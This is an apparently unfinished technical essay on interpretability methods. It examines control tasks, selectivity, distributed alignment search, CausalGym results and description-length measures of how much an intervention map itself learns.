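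It is hard to make a control task exactly as difficult as the real one. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word on which each word depends grammatically. In the control version, each distinct word always pointed to one of three targets, chosen at random: itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. The probe with one large hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. Perhaps a random rule with three options is easier to learn than English syntax.

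### Arbitrary words as outputs

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, adapted the control to interventions. Their 29 English grammar tasks use pairs of sentence openings that differ in one feature and require different next words. For example, "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators" with "are". At each layer and each region of the sentence, they looked for a single direction in the hidden state such that replacing the base's value along it with the source's changes the next word.

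They compared several ways to find the direction. DAS learns it by gradient descent on the network's output. A linear probe learns to tell the two classes of sentence apart without any information about the network's output, and its weight vector serves as the direction.

Arora and colleagues' control task keeps the two classes but replaces the next words with "dog" and "give". In a gender agreement task, for example, "he" becomes "dog" and "she" becomes "give". Hewitt and Liang's design would not transfer exactly, because the correct next word in these tasks already depends on which word fills one slot of the template. The replacement words come from Wu and colleagues, who had trained a map to make an untrained LLaMA more likely to predict them. Arora and colleagues used the same words in trained networks and required the map to make the network predict the correct one of the two.

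To measure success they used a log odds-ratio. Let y_b be the correct next word for the base and y_s the one for the source. With p for probabilities before the edit and p* for probabilities after it, the score is

log odds-ratio = log [ p(y_b) / p(y_s) × p*(y_s) / p*(y_b) ]

Suppose the network initially assigns "is" 20 times the probability of "are", and the edit reverses this ratio. The score is log(20 × 20), or about 6.0. An edit with no effect scores 0, and the score has no upper limit. Arora and colleagues took the highest average score of any region in each layer, then averaged these maxima over layers. To get selectivity, they subtracted the control score from the real score at every layer and region before taking the maxima and averaging.

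The table gives their results for five of the nine Pythia models they tested, averaged over all tasks:

| Parameters | DAS, raw score | Probe, raw score | DAS, selectivity | Probe, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| 70 million | 7.60 | 2.70 | 2.87 | 2.86 |
| 160 million | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.93 | 3.27 |
| 1 billion | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.34 | 4.24 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

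DAS has by far the highest raw score at every model size. In the model with 1 billion parameters, its edits changed the odds by a typical factor of about 46,000, compared with about 39 for the probe. But its selectivity is lower than the probe's in models with 160 million parameters or more. In the largest model, it is also lower than the 2.85 of a much simpler method, which uses the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes as its direction.

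The figures also put a lower limit on how well DAS did with "dog" and "give". Selectivity is the largest difference between the raw score and the control score at any region, so it is at least as high as the difference at the region where DAS had its best raw score. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the best raw score averages 10.74 and selectivity averages 3.34, so the control score at those regions must average at least 10.74 − 3.34 = 7.40. This corresponds to changing the odds between two irrelevant words by a factor of more than 1,600, with a single direction and 400 training examples.

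### How one direction can connect number to "dog"

When a rotation swaps a single coordinate, it reads and writes along the same direction. One might expect this to prevent it from connecting a singular subject to "dog". But the direction can be a compromise. Let u be a unit vector along which singular and plural sentences differ, and w a perpendicular unit vector that moves the output from "dog" towards "give". DAS can choose

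a = (u + w) / √2

If the source differs from the base by d along u and doesn't differ along w, the swap adds (d/2)(u + w) to the base. Half of the difference in number is therefore added along w, which pushes the output towards "give". If the difference in number is reversed, d changes sign and the push is towards "dog". This works even if the network doesn't connect number with these words, as long as it represents number and has some direction that affects the two words.

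The control task therefore matters for interventions on real outputs. The same compromise could connect number to "is" and "are" in a network that represents number at this point but doesn't use it to choose the verb. So a high raw score for DAS is weak evidence that the network uses number to choose the verb.

The probe cannot build such a connection. Because the control task keeps the classes, the probe learns the same direction for both tasks, and the control only measures whether this direction happens to affect "dog" and "give". The probe's advantage in selectivity therefore comes partly from the design of the comparison. Arora and colleagues similarly attribute much of DAS's advantage in raw score to its access to the model's outputs during training. The probe's raw score of 3.66 is lower than that of DAS, but it needs little correction because the probe's training could not have created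 an effect on "is" and "are".

### Reading the selectivity scores

The probe's selectivity in the 1-billion-parameter model is 4.24, higher than its raw score of 3.66. This is possible because control scores can be negative. If swapping the direction moves "dog" and "give" the wrong way, the control score is negative, and subtracting it increases the real score. Suppose a layer has two regions, with real scores of 3.0 and 2.8 and control scores of 0.1 and −0.9. The layer's raw score is the higher of the two real scores, 3.0. After subtraction the regions have 2.9 and 3.7, so the layer's selectivity is 3.7.

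Taking the maximum after subtraction therefore favours regions where the control score happened to be low. Even random directions benefit slightly, rising from 0.03 to 0.04 in the same model. The probe's gain of 0.58 is too large to be the same effect. One possible reason is that "dog" and "give" are real words with grammatical properties. "Give" can follow a plural subject, for instance, so a direction that encodes grammatical number may well affect the two words. The sign of the effect would depend on which word was assigned to each class.

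Another problem favours DAS. The log odds-ratio measures how far the edit moves the odds, but the training loss depends only on where they end up. In the earlier example, the odds of "is" over "are" began at 20 to 1 and the edit reversed them, for a score of 6.0. In the control task, there is no reason for "dog" to be more likely after singular sentences, so the odds begin at about 1 to 1 on average. If the edit again brings the odds to 20 to 1, the score is log 20, or 3.0. The map's selectivity is then 3.0, even though it was equally successful at both tasks.

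That is close to the selectivities Arora and colleagues found for DAS. Without the odds before and after the edit, we can't tell how much of the 3.34 in the 1-billion-parameter model comes from this head start and how much from a connection the network already makes. IIA avoids the problem because it counts only final answers, although it can't distinguish two maps that both get every answer right. Reporting the final odds for both tasks, as well as the difference between the scores, would help.

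### What to make arbitrary

"Dog" and "give" make the output arbitrary but leave the classes real. Other controls leave the outputs alone and interfere with the variable, so a high score on one of them points to a different weakness:

| Control | What the hidden state offers | What the map must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant output words | The real classes | A connection from class to output |
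| Shuffled counterfactual labels | Nothing that predicts the label | A memory of each training pair |
| Random variables | The identity of each input | A memory of each input's assigned values |
| A wrong but plausible algorithm | Real properties of the input | The variable, its effect on the output, or both |

*Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, by Sheng-Wei Ming, reports two of these tests on BERT's entailment task. When Ming shuffled the counterfactual labels among the base-source pairs, DAS reached an IIA of 0.507. When Ming instead gave every example two random binary values and derived the counterfactual labels from them, IIA was 0.503. The correct algorithm gave 0.952 with the same network and settings. Ming concludes that the rotation is not powerful enough to fit arbitrary counterfactual labels.

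In CausalGym, a single direction was enough to produce arbitrary words. The hidden state there contains a class that predicts which word should come out, whereas in Ming's tests it contains no such information, so the two results need not conflict. Together they suggest that DAS can easily attach a new output to information already in the hidden state, but has much more trouble memorising labels that follow no pattern.

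Even this conclusion depends on how the scores were obtained. On new test pairs, shuffled labels give an IIA of about 0.50 for any map, even a lookup table that has memorised every training pair, because there is no pattern to carry over. Capacity therefore has to be tested on the training data. Ming reports a training loss of 77 for the correct algorithm, 680 for shuffled labels and 2,373 for random variables, so the maps failed to memorise their labels. But they had only five passes through 24,000 examples, and on a network with random weights, a map's loss stayed on a plateau for thousands of steps before dropping. Ming's result applies to rotations trained for this long, and a RevNet might do better.

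Hewitt and Liang assigned random tags to words rather than to individual occurrences, which avoided the problem of new test data. They could then test the probe on familiar words in new sentences, where memorisation would raise its score. One could do the same for interventions by giving each name or noun a random binary value, using that value as the variable, and testing on new sentences with the same words. This would measure memorisation more directly than either of Ming's tests.

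A control can be designed to test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's chain of thought will produce the right answer when patched into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. The paper therefore uses two controls. One gives all states at the same position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from the position. The other shuffles the real labels within each position, which keeps position as predictive as before but makes everything else uninformative. Probes are scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a successful state above a failed one. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled control. This difference,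 called selectivity, averaged 0.284 in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 0.263 in a Qwen model with 7 billion.

### Wrong but plausible algorithms

Ming acknowledges testing only obviously wrong algorithms. An algorithm that solves the task using variables the network could reasonably have learned is far more likely to mislead a researcher.

Wu and colleagues tested two such algorithms on Alpaca. One used the midpoint of the price interval, and the other treated its two bounds as a single variable. Neither exceeded an IIA of 0.72, whereas the algorithm that checks the amount against the lower bound reached 0.90 and the one that checks it against both bounds reached 0.86. Training raised IIA above that of random rotations by roughly 0.1 for the two weaker algorithms and by up to 0.4 for the others.

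This is reassuring, because the same kind of map, trained on the same network, did not fit every algorithm that solves the task. But Wu and colleagues rejected the two weaker algorithms because their scores were low. If one of them had scored 0.90, they would presumably have counted it as a discovery. An algorithm can serve as a negative control only if there is independent reason to think the network doesn't use it. The clearest case would be a network that researchers have trained to follow a different algorithm.

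A low score for a wrong algorithm can also be misleading, since it doesn't necessarily mean that RevNets can't produce arbitrary behaviour. In hierarchical equality, the RevNet that fits two algorithms almost perfectly stays near 50% on the one that carries x1 forward. Sutter and colleagues attribute the failure to this RevNet's limited capacity.

This algorithm is probably harder because of the variables it uses. The equalities L and R are each either true or false, and a map can compute them for each input before the swap. Afterwards, it only has to steer the network to one of two answers based on two truth values. By contrast, x1 is a vector of four numbers. After the swap, the source's x1 must be compared with the base's x2, a combination that neither input contained. The map cannot compute the result in advance, so it must either learn a general comparison or rely on the network to make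 one.

A fair control algorithm should therefore have variables with as many possible values as the real algorithm's, and intervening on them should change the answer equally often. Otherwise the difference in scores may only reflect that one algorithm is harder to train for than the other. Hewitt and Liang's dependency task had the same problem, except that its control was too easy rather than too hard.

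### Controls without retraining

In more recent work on grammar, researchers often train an intervention on the real task and use the control only to test it. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) studied sentences in which a word near the beginning leaves a gap later on. For example, "I know who the man liked" is complete, but "I know that the man liked" needs an object such as "him". They trained single-direction DAS on some of these constructions and tested whether it worked on others.

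One control task was subject-verb agreement, which involves a similar distance between words but no gap. The other used the same two continuations, a full stop and "him", but made the choice depend on whether the verb takes an object. If DAS had only learned to push the output towards a full stop, the intervention might also have worked in this second task. At every position in single-clause sentences, the intervention transferred significantly better to other gap constructions than to either control.

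The control with matching outputs is most informative at the verb. At earlier positions, its paired sentences differ only in ways unrelated to the continuation, such as "Last night" and "Yesterday". An interchange intervention changes the base activation only by its difference from the source along the intervention's direction. If there is no relevant difference, the intervention will have little effect, even if its direction directly affects whether the model predicts a full stop.

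*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to fifteen languages and four models. One of its controls keeps openings such as "The man/men beside the car" but scores the unrelated words "dog" and "run". Interventions trained in one language worked significantly better in other languages than on this control.

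The labels resemble CausalGym's, and both designs cite Hewitt and Liang, but the experiments test different things. In CausalGym, Arora and colleagues train a new direction to produce "dog" and "give", which measures what the training can achieve. In the multilingual study, the researchers don't train a direction to produce "dog" and "run", so a low score shows only that the direction for "is" and "are" doesn't affect unrelated words. A direction that DAS constructed by the compromise described above could easily pass this control. In a test more relevant to that possibility, the researchers replaced the trained outputs with other words that the grammar allows in the same place, and transfer again tended to exceed the controls. A connection built only for the original pair would be less likely to extend to new words, although words with similar grammar may also share output directions.

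### Should a method lose points for memorising?

Selectivity is still a standard baseline for probes, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes it as one. But within a year of selectivity's introduction, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) argued that it rests on a mistake.

They argue that the goal of probing is to estimate mutual information, the amount by which knowing the hidden state R reduces uncertainty about a label T. A probe's loss cannot fall below the uncertainty that remains about T once R is known. Apart from sampling error, every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the most accurate probe gives the tightest bound. On this view, there is no difference between a hidden state encoding a property and a probe learning to extract it, so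 one should always use the best probe available.

In a control task, every distinct word has a fixed random tag, so the best solution is a lookup table that remembers each word's tag and guesses the most frequent tag for unknown words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to penalise memorising, since people learn words partly that way.

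Pimentel and colleagues proposed replacing control tasks with control functions, which change the hidden state and leave the labels unchanged. One replaces each hidden state from BERT with a fixed vector for the word, which removes the context. BERT's hidden states gave better estimates for parts of speech than these fixed vectors in only five of eleven languages. They also showed that if every sentence has its own hidden states, those states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence. A perfect probe would therefore reveal facts about the language and nothing about BERT. They concluded that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract information, but did not propose a way to measure this.

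Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction between what a hidden state encodes and what a probe learns. A probe's expected loss breaks down as

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, I(T; R) is the mutual information, and KL is the extra loss because the probe falls short of the best possible predictions. A low loss can come from an informative hidden state or from a probe that has learned the task well. This is correct, but it doesn't refute Pimentel and colleagues, because KL cannot be negative and even a perfect probe cannot extract information that isn't there. What the formula does show is that comparing losses can confuse the amount of information with the ease of extracting it.

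Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent ways to select a probe, but their experiments support this only weakly. Across more than 10,000 settings, the two criteria had rank correlations of 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They call this strong agreement because switching between accuracy and loss within one criterion gives similarly low correlations. A more natural reading is that all these rankings are quite unstable.

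Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) give a better reply in *Conditional probing*. They reject mutual information as the goal, because an encrypted document contains the same information about its topic as the original, but a reader without the key can use only the original. They propose measuring the information that a specified family of probes, such as linear ones, can use. To remove what the word alone explains, they give one probe both the word's vector and the hidden state, give another only the word's vector, and subtract the second result from the first. By this measure, ELMo's first layer contains slightly more information about parts of speech than the second (0.22 bits against 0.20), whereas selectivity had favoured the second layer by a wide margin. Word identity does seem to inflate the first layer's accuracy, as selectivity had indicated, but selectivity does not reliably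 measure how much information remains.

In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompting scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This small gap made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, but other tests in the same study suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. If the assumption were true, the probe should learn random labels equally well from any representation.

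### From probes to interventions

Much of the dispute over probing changes when the method edits the network. Pimentel and colleagues can recommend the most powerful probe because the information in the hidden state limits what any probe can do, but interventions have no comparable limit. Under the assumptions of the theorem by Sutter and colleagues, some alignment map gives a perfect score for every algorithm, so always choosing the best map would confirm every algorithm. Pimentel also co-authored that paper, which says that the trade-off between a map's complexity and its accuracy revives the probing debate, and that the original debate is unresolved.

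Pimentel and colleagues rejected the distinction between what a network works out and what a probe works out, since a hidden state contains the same amount of information about a word's part of speech in either case, whether the network is BERT or the work is left to the probe. The distinction is essential for interventions, because a claim that a network uses a variable is about what the network's own later layers do. That claim is false if only the learned map connects the variable to the output.

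Their complaint about memorisation applies to Ming's random variables, which a map can fit only by remembering individual inputs, but not to "dog" and "give", which a map can learn to produce by connecting a real class to new outputs. The corresponding complaint there would be that DAS shouldn't be penalised for an ability it may not have used. A map that can be trained to produce "dog" may still have found the direction that the network uses for "is". Low selectivity shows only that a high raw score would have been likely whether or not the variable was present.

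Random labels are a greater problem for interventions than for probes. In the prompting study, it was unclear whether the hidden states helped with the control task. In CausalGym they do, because the classes are real and the network represents them. The control score therefore reflects both information in the network and a connection made by the map, so subtracting it can remove evidence for the variable along with the method's contribution. Adding a control in which the classes are random as well could separate the two. If DAS succeeds with real classes and arbitrary words but fails with random classes, the hidden state contains the class and the map connects it to the words.

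The reply by Hewitt and colleagues applies most directly here. An alignment between a network and an algorithm depends on the family of maps, just as usable information depends on the family of probes, so a control task is informative only about the family it is run on. Ming's 0.503 for a rotation is therefore no reason to trust a RevNet. Within one family, what a map can learn also depends on the number of free parameters, the amount of training data and the length of training. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers a way to include such factors in the score, by counting the bits needed to describe the labels together with the probe that predicts them.

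## How much of the behaviour is stored in the intervention itself?

Control tasks show that a map can learn a behaviour the network lacks, but they don't measure how much the map had to learn in a particular case. Researchers can limit how much a map learns by giving it few parameters or little training data. Such a map can't store much of the behaviour, so a high IIA would have to come mostly from the network. The easiest way to measure a map's capacity is to count its parameters.

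### Counting free parameters

The Pythia model with 410 million parameters has hidden states with 1,024 coordinates. A rotation of a space with d coordinates has d(d − 1)/2 free parameters, here 523,776. But most of them make no difference to an interchange intervention. Rotating the k swapped coordinates among themselves leaves the edit unchanged, and so does rotating the other d − k. Only the choice of subspace matters:

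free parameters = d(d − 1)/2 − k(k − 1)/2 − (d − k)(d − k − 1)/2 = k(d − k)

A general linear map can read from one subspace and write to another, which doubles the number.

A reversible network needs a separate parameter count. For Pythia, Sutter and colleagues used RevNets with a hidden size of 64 and up to eight layers, and swapped half of the coordinates. Each layer contains two functions that each take in and return 512 numbers. If each function is a network with one hidden layer of 64 units, it has 512 × 64 + 64 weights and biases for the hidden layer and 64 × 512 + 512 for the output, or 66,112 in total.

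| Map for Pythia-410m | Free parameters |
|---|---|
| Rotation, one coordinate swapped | 1,023 |
| General linear map, one coordinate swapped | 2,046 |
| Rotation, half the coordinates swapped | 262,144 |
| RevNet, one layer | 132,224 |
| RevNet, two layers | 264,448 |
| RevNet, eight layers | 1,057,792 |

By this count, a two-layer RevNet is hardly larger than a rotation that swaps half the space, and a one-layer RevNet is half as large. Yet both RevNets reached perfect IIA during Pythia's training, while the rotation only came close.

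The difference was much greater on the logical formula over three equalities, for which Sutter and colleagues used networks with 24 neurons per layer. For one of the two algorithms, which combines two "and" statements with "or", rotations gave an IIA that approached 0.5 in the later layers, while a one-layer RevNet with a hidden size of 4 was nearly perfect. Under the same assumption about its functions, this RevNet has 224 parameters, against 144 for a rotation that swaps 12 coordinates. The kind of function the parameters can compute clearly matters more here than the number of parameters.

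### Small interventions that change a great deal

A low parameter count would be reassuring if small interventions could only make small changes to behaviour. Research on adapting language models suggests otherwise. *ReFT* (2024) introduced representation finetuning, which freezes a language model and trains interventions on its hidden states to make it better at a task. Its main version comes directly from DAS. If R is a matrix whose r rows span the swapped subspace, the DAS edit is

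b′ = b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb)

Representation finetuning has no source input. It replaces Rs, the part taken from the source, with a value computed from the hidden state h itself:

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + c − Rh)

Training adjusts R, W and c so that the model gives the right answers. With r = 4 and hidden states of 4,096 coordinates, one such intervention has 32,772 parameters. The rotation matrix for Alpaca has about 500 times as many entries.

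*ReFT* reports better results for LLaMA models on eight sets of commonsense questions than any earlier method that trains only a small number of parameters. Its interventions, spread over several layers and token positions, had 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA, a popular method that adds small trainable matrices to the weights. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) still treats the four-dimensional version of ReFT as a competitive baseline for steering models.

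*ReFT* describes DAS as "highly expressive" and takes this as a reason to expect that similar interventions could control a model. The same expressiveness is a problem if DAS is meant to find out what a model already does. It is also awkward for anyone who relies on an intervention's small parameter count to argue that it stores little of the behaviour.

The evidence has limits, however. A DAS edit can only write values that some source input produces, whereas representation finetuning can compute new ones through W and c. The intervention surely doesn't contain the answers to thousands of commonsense questions, so the model must supply most of that knowledge. A small map can therefore have a large effect by drawing on abilities the network already has, even if the network wouldn't normally use them for that behaviour.

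A large parameter count can also be misleading. A random rotation of a 4,096-dimensional space has 8.4 million free parameters, but it contains no information about the task and can be recreated from a short program and a random seed. The important quantity is how much the map learned from its counterfactual labels.

### How many labels can a map store?

The training data put an upper limit on this. If the labels are True and False, each carries at most one bit, so a map trained on n base-source pairs can't learn more than n bits from them, however many parameters it has. (The map can also adapt to the network's hidden states and gradients, but these are available without the labels.)

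Even a tight limit on how much information an intervention can learn may leave room for a false result. In CausalGym, DAS learned to connect grammatical classes to "dog" and "give" from 400 training examples per task, which supply at most 400 bits. Learning to connect two things the network already represents takes few bits.

Memorising takes much more capacity, as Sutter and colleagues found when they investigated why their RevNet failed on the hierarchical equality algorithm that carries x1 forward. Their theorem doesn't guarantee that a map will generalise, so they measured IIA on the training pairs. The RevNet reached an IIA of more than 0.99 with 1,000 pairs, but didn't exceed 0.55 with the usual 1,280,000.

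The larger set is much harder because the RevNet can't memorise it. Assuming the same kind of functions as before, a ten-layer RevNet for this 16-neuron network has 5,600 parameters. By a rough calculation, memorising a thousand labels would take less than a fifth of a bit per parameter, while the full set would take about 229. Computers usually store each parameter in 32 bits or fewer, so to succeed on the full set, the RevNet would have to find a rule that covers most of the pairs, either by itself or by using the network.

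IIA is also a poor measure of how much a map has stored. An accuracy of a on n equally frequent binary labels is worth

n (1 − H(a)) bits, where H(a) = − a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

For 1,000 labels and an accuracy of 0.99, this gives about 919 bits. For 1,280,000 labels and an accuracy of 0.55, it gives about 9,200 bits. Since 0.55 is an upper bound, the less accurate map may have stored anywhere from nothing to about ten times as much as the more accurate one.

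Sutter and colleagues conclude that the RevNet lacks the capacity for this algorithm. All 1,280,000 inputs they checked had different hidden states, so those states seem to retain the necessary information. But the RevNet's training may also have stopped too soon. They ended a run after five passes through the data without improvement (1,000 steps at their batch size), so a plateau as long as the one they saw with their untrained Pythia model would have ended it.

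A result at a single training-set size therefore gives little information. The learning curve, which shows how quickly the map learns as the number of pairs grows, is more informative, and description length expresses it as a number of bits.

### Sending the labels

Suppose a sender has a network's hidden states and their labels, while a receiver has only the hidden states. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. With K possible labels, sending n of them without any prediction takes n log₂ K bits. If a probe can predict the labels from the hidden states, the message can be shorter, because a label to which the probe assigns probability p takes only −log₂ p bits. But the receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so the message must also account for it. The total number of bits is the description length, which Voita and Titov calculate in two ways in *Information-Theoretic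 Probing with Minimum Description Length*.

The online code never sends the probe. The sender transmits a first block of labels without prediction. Both sides then train the same probe on this block, using the same random seed, and the sender uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the receiver has all the labels. If t₁ is the size of the first block and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks, the length is

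L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | hidden states in block i + 1)

Voita and Titov split the data into blocks that end at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100%. A probe that needs most of the data to predict well gives a longer code than one that needs only a few examples, even if both end up equally accurate.

The variational code pays for the probe's weights directly. The two sides agree on a prior α, a probability distribution over the weights before training. Training then produces a second distribution β, which is narrow for weights that need precise values and wide for those that don't:

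L_variational = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β Σ log₂ p(label | hidden state)

The first term measures how far β has moved from the prior, which gives the number of bits needed to describe the probe. The second is the number of bits needed to describe the labels, averaged over probes drawn from β. Weights that can vary freely add almost no bits, so bit counts and parameter counts can differ greatly. For example, a direction in Pythia's 1,024-dimensional space has 1,023 free parameters. If every direction is equally likely beforehand, specifying one takes roughly 500 bits to within 45 degrees and about 2,600 bits to within 10 degrees.

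Voita and Titov tested both codes on real part-of-speech tags and on Hewitt and Liang's random ones. Lengths below are for the online code, in kilobits, with a probe of two hidden layers:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
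| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

Encoding the tags without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits. At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, so selectivity would be negative. But the code is much longer for the random tags, because the probe has to learn them word by word.

The variational code gave similar results and also showed how large a probe each task needed, because its training removes units that add more to the code length than they save. The probe's two hidden layers began with 1,000 units each. At ELMo's layer 1, the probe for real tags kept 55 units in the first hidden layer and 35 in the second, while the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260.

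Description length also separated trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy did. In another set of experiments, Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random matrices. At layer 1, accuracy at labelling parts of speech fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. For labelling phrases, the code grew from 570 to 1,081 kilobits.

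### A worked example for an intervention

The same method could apply to alignment maps. Sutter and colleagues mention description length as one response to the probing debate, but they don't calculate it for their own maps, so all the numbers in the following example are invented.

For the variable L in hierarchical equality, the receiver has 6,400 base-source pairs and the frozen network, but not the counterfactual labels. The sender transmits the first 100 labels at one bit each. Both sides train an alignment map on these pairs, use the edited network's output probabilities to encode the next 100 labels, retrain, and continue with blocks that double in size.

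They do this three times: with the trained network, with an untrained one, and with an ordinary classifier that has as many parameters as the map but sees only the two inputs and has no access to either network. The classifier shows what it costs to learn the behaviour from scratch. The table gives the bits needed for each block:

| Labels sent | Map on trained network | Map on untrained network | Classifier on inputs |
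|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Next 100 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Next 200 | 60 | 200 | 200 |
| Next 400 | 40 | 380 | 380 |
| Next 800 | 40 | 640 | 680 |
| Next 1,600 | 32 | 800 | 880 |
| Next 3,200 | 32 | 320 | 320 |
| Total | 364 | 2,540 | 2,660 |

Suppose that after training on all 6,400 pairs, the classifier, the map on the untrained network and the map on the trained network each get 99% of new pairs right. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish them. But the map on the untrained network saves only 120 bits compared with the classifier, so it must have learned almost all of the behaviour from the labels. The map on the trained network saves 2,296 bits, so the network supplied something that the map would otherwise have had to learn.

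We can also estimate how much each map has stored. Voita and Titov suggest subtracting the number of bits needed to send the labels to a receiver who already has the final probe from the online length. If that number is 64 (0.01 bits per label), the map on the trained network holds about 300 bits and the one on the untrained network about 2,476.

The whole behaviour could fit in 300 bits. If the source's objects are called s1 to s4 and the base's b1 to b4, the rule for the counterfactual labels is `(s1==s2)==(b3==b4)`. That is 18 characters, or 144 bits at eight bits per character, and a receiver with a suitable interpreter would need very little else. The absolute number of bits therefore can't show that the network, rather than the intervention, computes the behaviour. The evidence for that comes from the comparison with the classifier, which has to learn the same rule by gradient descent.

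A map trained too briefly on each block would seem to need far more labels than it does. The pairs should use fresh inputs, because a map that memorised a limited set of inputs could appear to have generalised to new pairs.

Even a well-measured short code wouldn't prove that the network uses the variable, because connecting grammatical number to "dog" and "give" might take few labels too. Repeating the measurement with these words would show how many bits such a connection takes. If "is" and "are" needed about as many, their short code would be no evidence of an existing connection.

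### Plotting the whole trade-off

Description length combines accuracy and complexity in one number. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, recommend reporting them separately, because either can mislead when optimised alone. The accuracy of the most accurate probe mainly reflects how much information the sentence contains, as Pimentel had argued before. Judged by the simplest probes, BERT would encode less grammar than a representation that just gives each word its own coordinate, because a word's identity is often enough to guess its part of speech.

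They therefore train many probes of different complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. These probes form a curve, the Pareto frontier, which shows the best accuracy at each level of complexity.

Pimentel and colleagues measured the complexity of linear probes by the rank of the weight matrix or by its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. They also used a more general measure that works for any probe architecture. They trained the probe on shuffled labels and recorded its accuracy on those same training examples, which shows how well the probe can memorise.

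This last measure would suit alignment maps well because it puts rotations and RevNets on the same axis. A researcher could plot each map's IIA on new pairs against its IIA on training pairs with shuffled counterfactual labels, with separate curves for the trained and untrained networks. For Pythia-410m, the curves would be far apart for the rotation and meet near 100% for the eight-layer RevNet. The most convincing evidence would come from the simple maps, where the trained network scores highly and the untrained one doesn't.

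Pimentel and colleagues also summarise each curve by the area under it, which they call the Pareto hypervolume. The area depends on where the complexity axis ends. Suppose IIA, rescaled so that guessing counts as 0, jumps from 0 to 1 at complexity 1 in a trained network and at complexity 4 in an untrained one. If the axis ends at 5, the areas are 4 and 1. If it ends at 100, they are 99 and 96, and the networks look almost identical. The difference is 3 in both cases, so it is a safer summary than the ratio, but it still changes if the axis is logarithmic. Pimentel and colleagues advise against presenting the area without the curve.

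### Measuring adaptation and explanation in bits

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) apply similar ideas beyond probes in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They ask how much information it takes to make a language model perform a task. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score with access to the model's weights. The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or the weights of a small adapter. Nobody can compute this minimum, so they search for short programs that reach the score, and the length of each one is an upper bound on the complexity.

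One of these programs, only 4,358 bits long (about 545 bytes), raised Olmo3-32B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to 72.2%. Without help, the pre-trained models tested, including Olmo3-32B, scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. The program is far too short to contain a general method for solving such problems, so the model must have supplied the method.

Randomly initialised models provide the control. The best score that Vergara-Browne and colleagues obtained on GSM8K from an untrained Olmo3-7B was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% after pre-training. By contrast, a RevNet could perfectly align untrained Pythia models with an algorithm for indirect object identification. That task has two possible answers and reuses the same names in training and testing, so a map can learn it while relying little on the network. If the counterfactual behaviour were as rich as solving mathematics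 problems, the map could supply much less of it. But researchers usually choose simple behaviours because they need an exact algorithm to supply the counterfactual labels.

The study also supports using the size of a map's training data, rather than its number of parameters, to bound how much information the map holds. The largest finetuning dataset in the study takes up only about 3 × 10⁷ bits, and anyone with the original model can repeat the finetuning from it. The dataset is therefore a shorter description of the changes made by finetuning than a compressed copy of those changes. Some researchers had compressed them to about one bit per parameter, which they considered very little, but that is 3 × 10⁹ bits for a model with 3 billion parameters.

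Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, also use description length to judge explanations of a network. They divide the description length of a network's behaviour into the length of the explanation and the length of the corrections needed to recover the behaviour from it. They then look for the simplest explanation within a set limit on error, rather than minimising the sum as is usual, because a network's function is known exactly and contains no noise that an explanation should ignore.

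They also require the explanation to be accurate for each component it covers, not just for the network's output. IIA doesn't require this, because it measures only the network's answers after a swap.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, look for short descriptions in the weights themselves. They split the weight matrices of a language model with 67 million parameters into many simple parts, which they train so that each input needs only a few. The model must keep its behaviour when they remove the other parts, even in the combinations most likely to cause damage. This protects against descriptions that are short only because they leave out something the network needs. They too ask what kind of description should be short.

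### Who sets the exchange rate?

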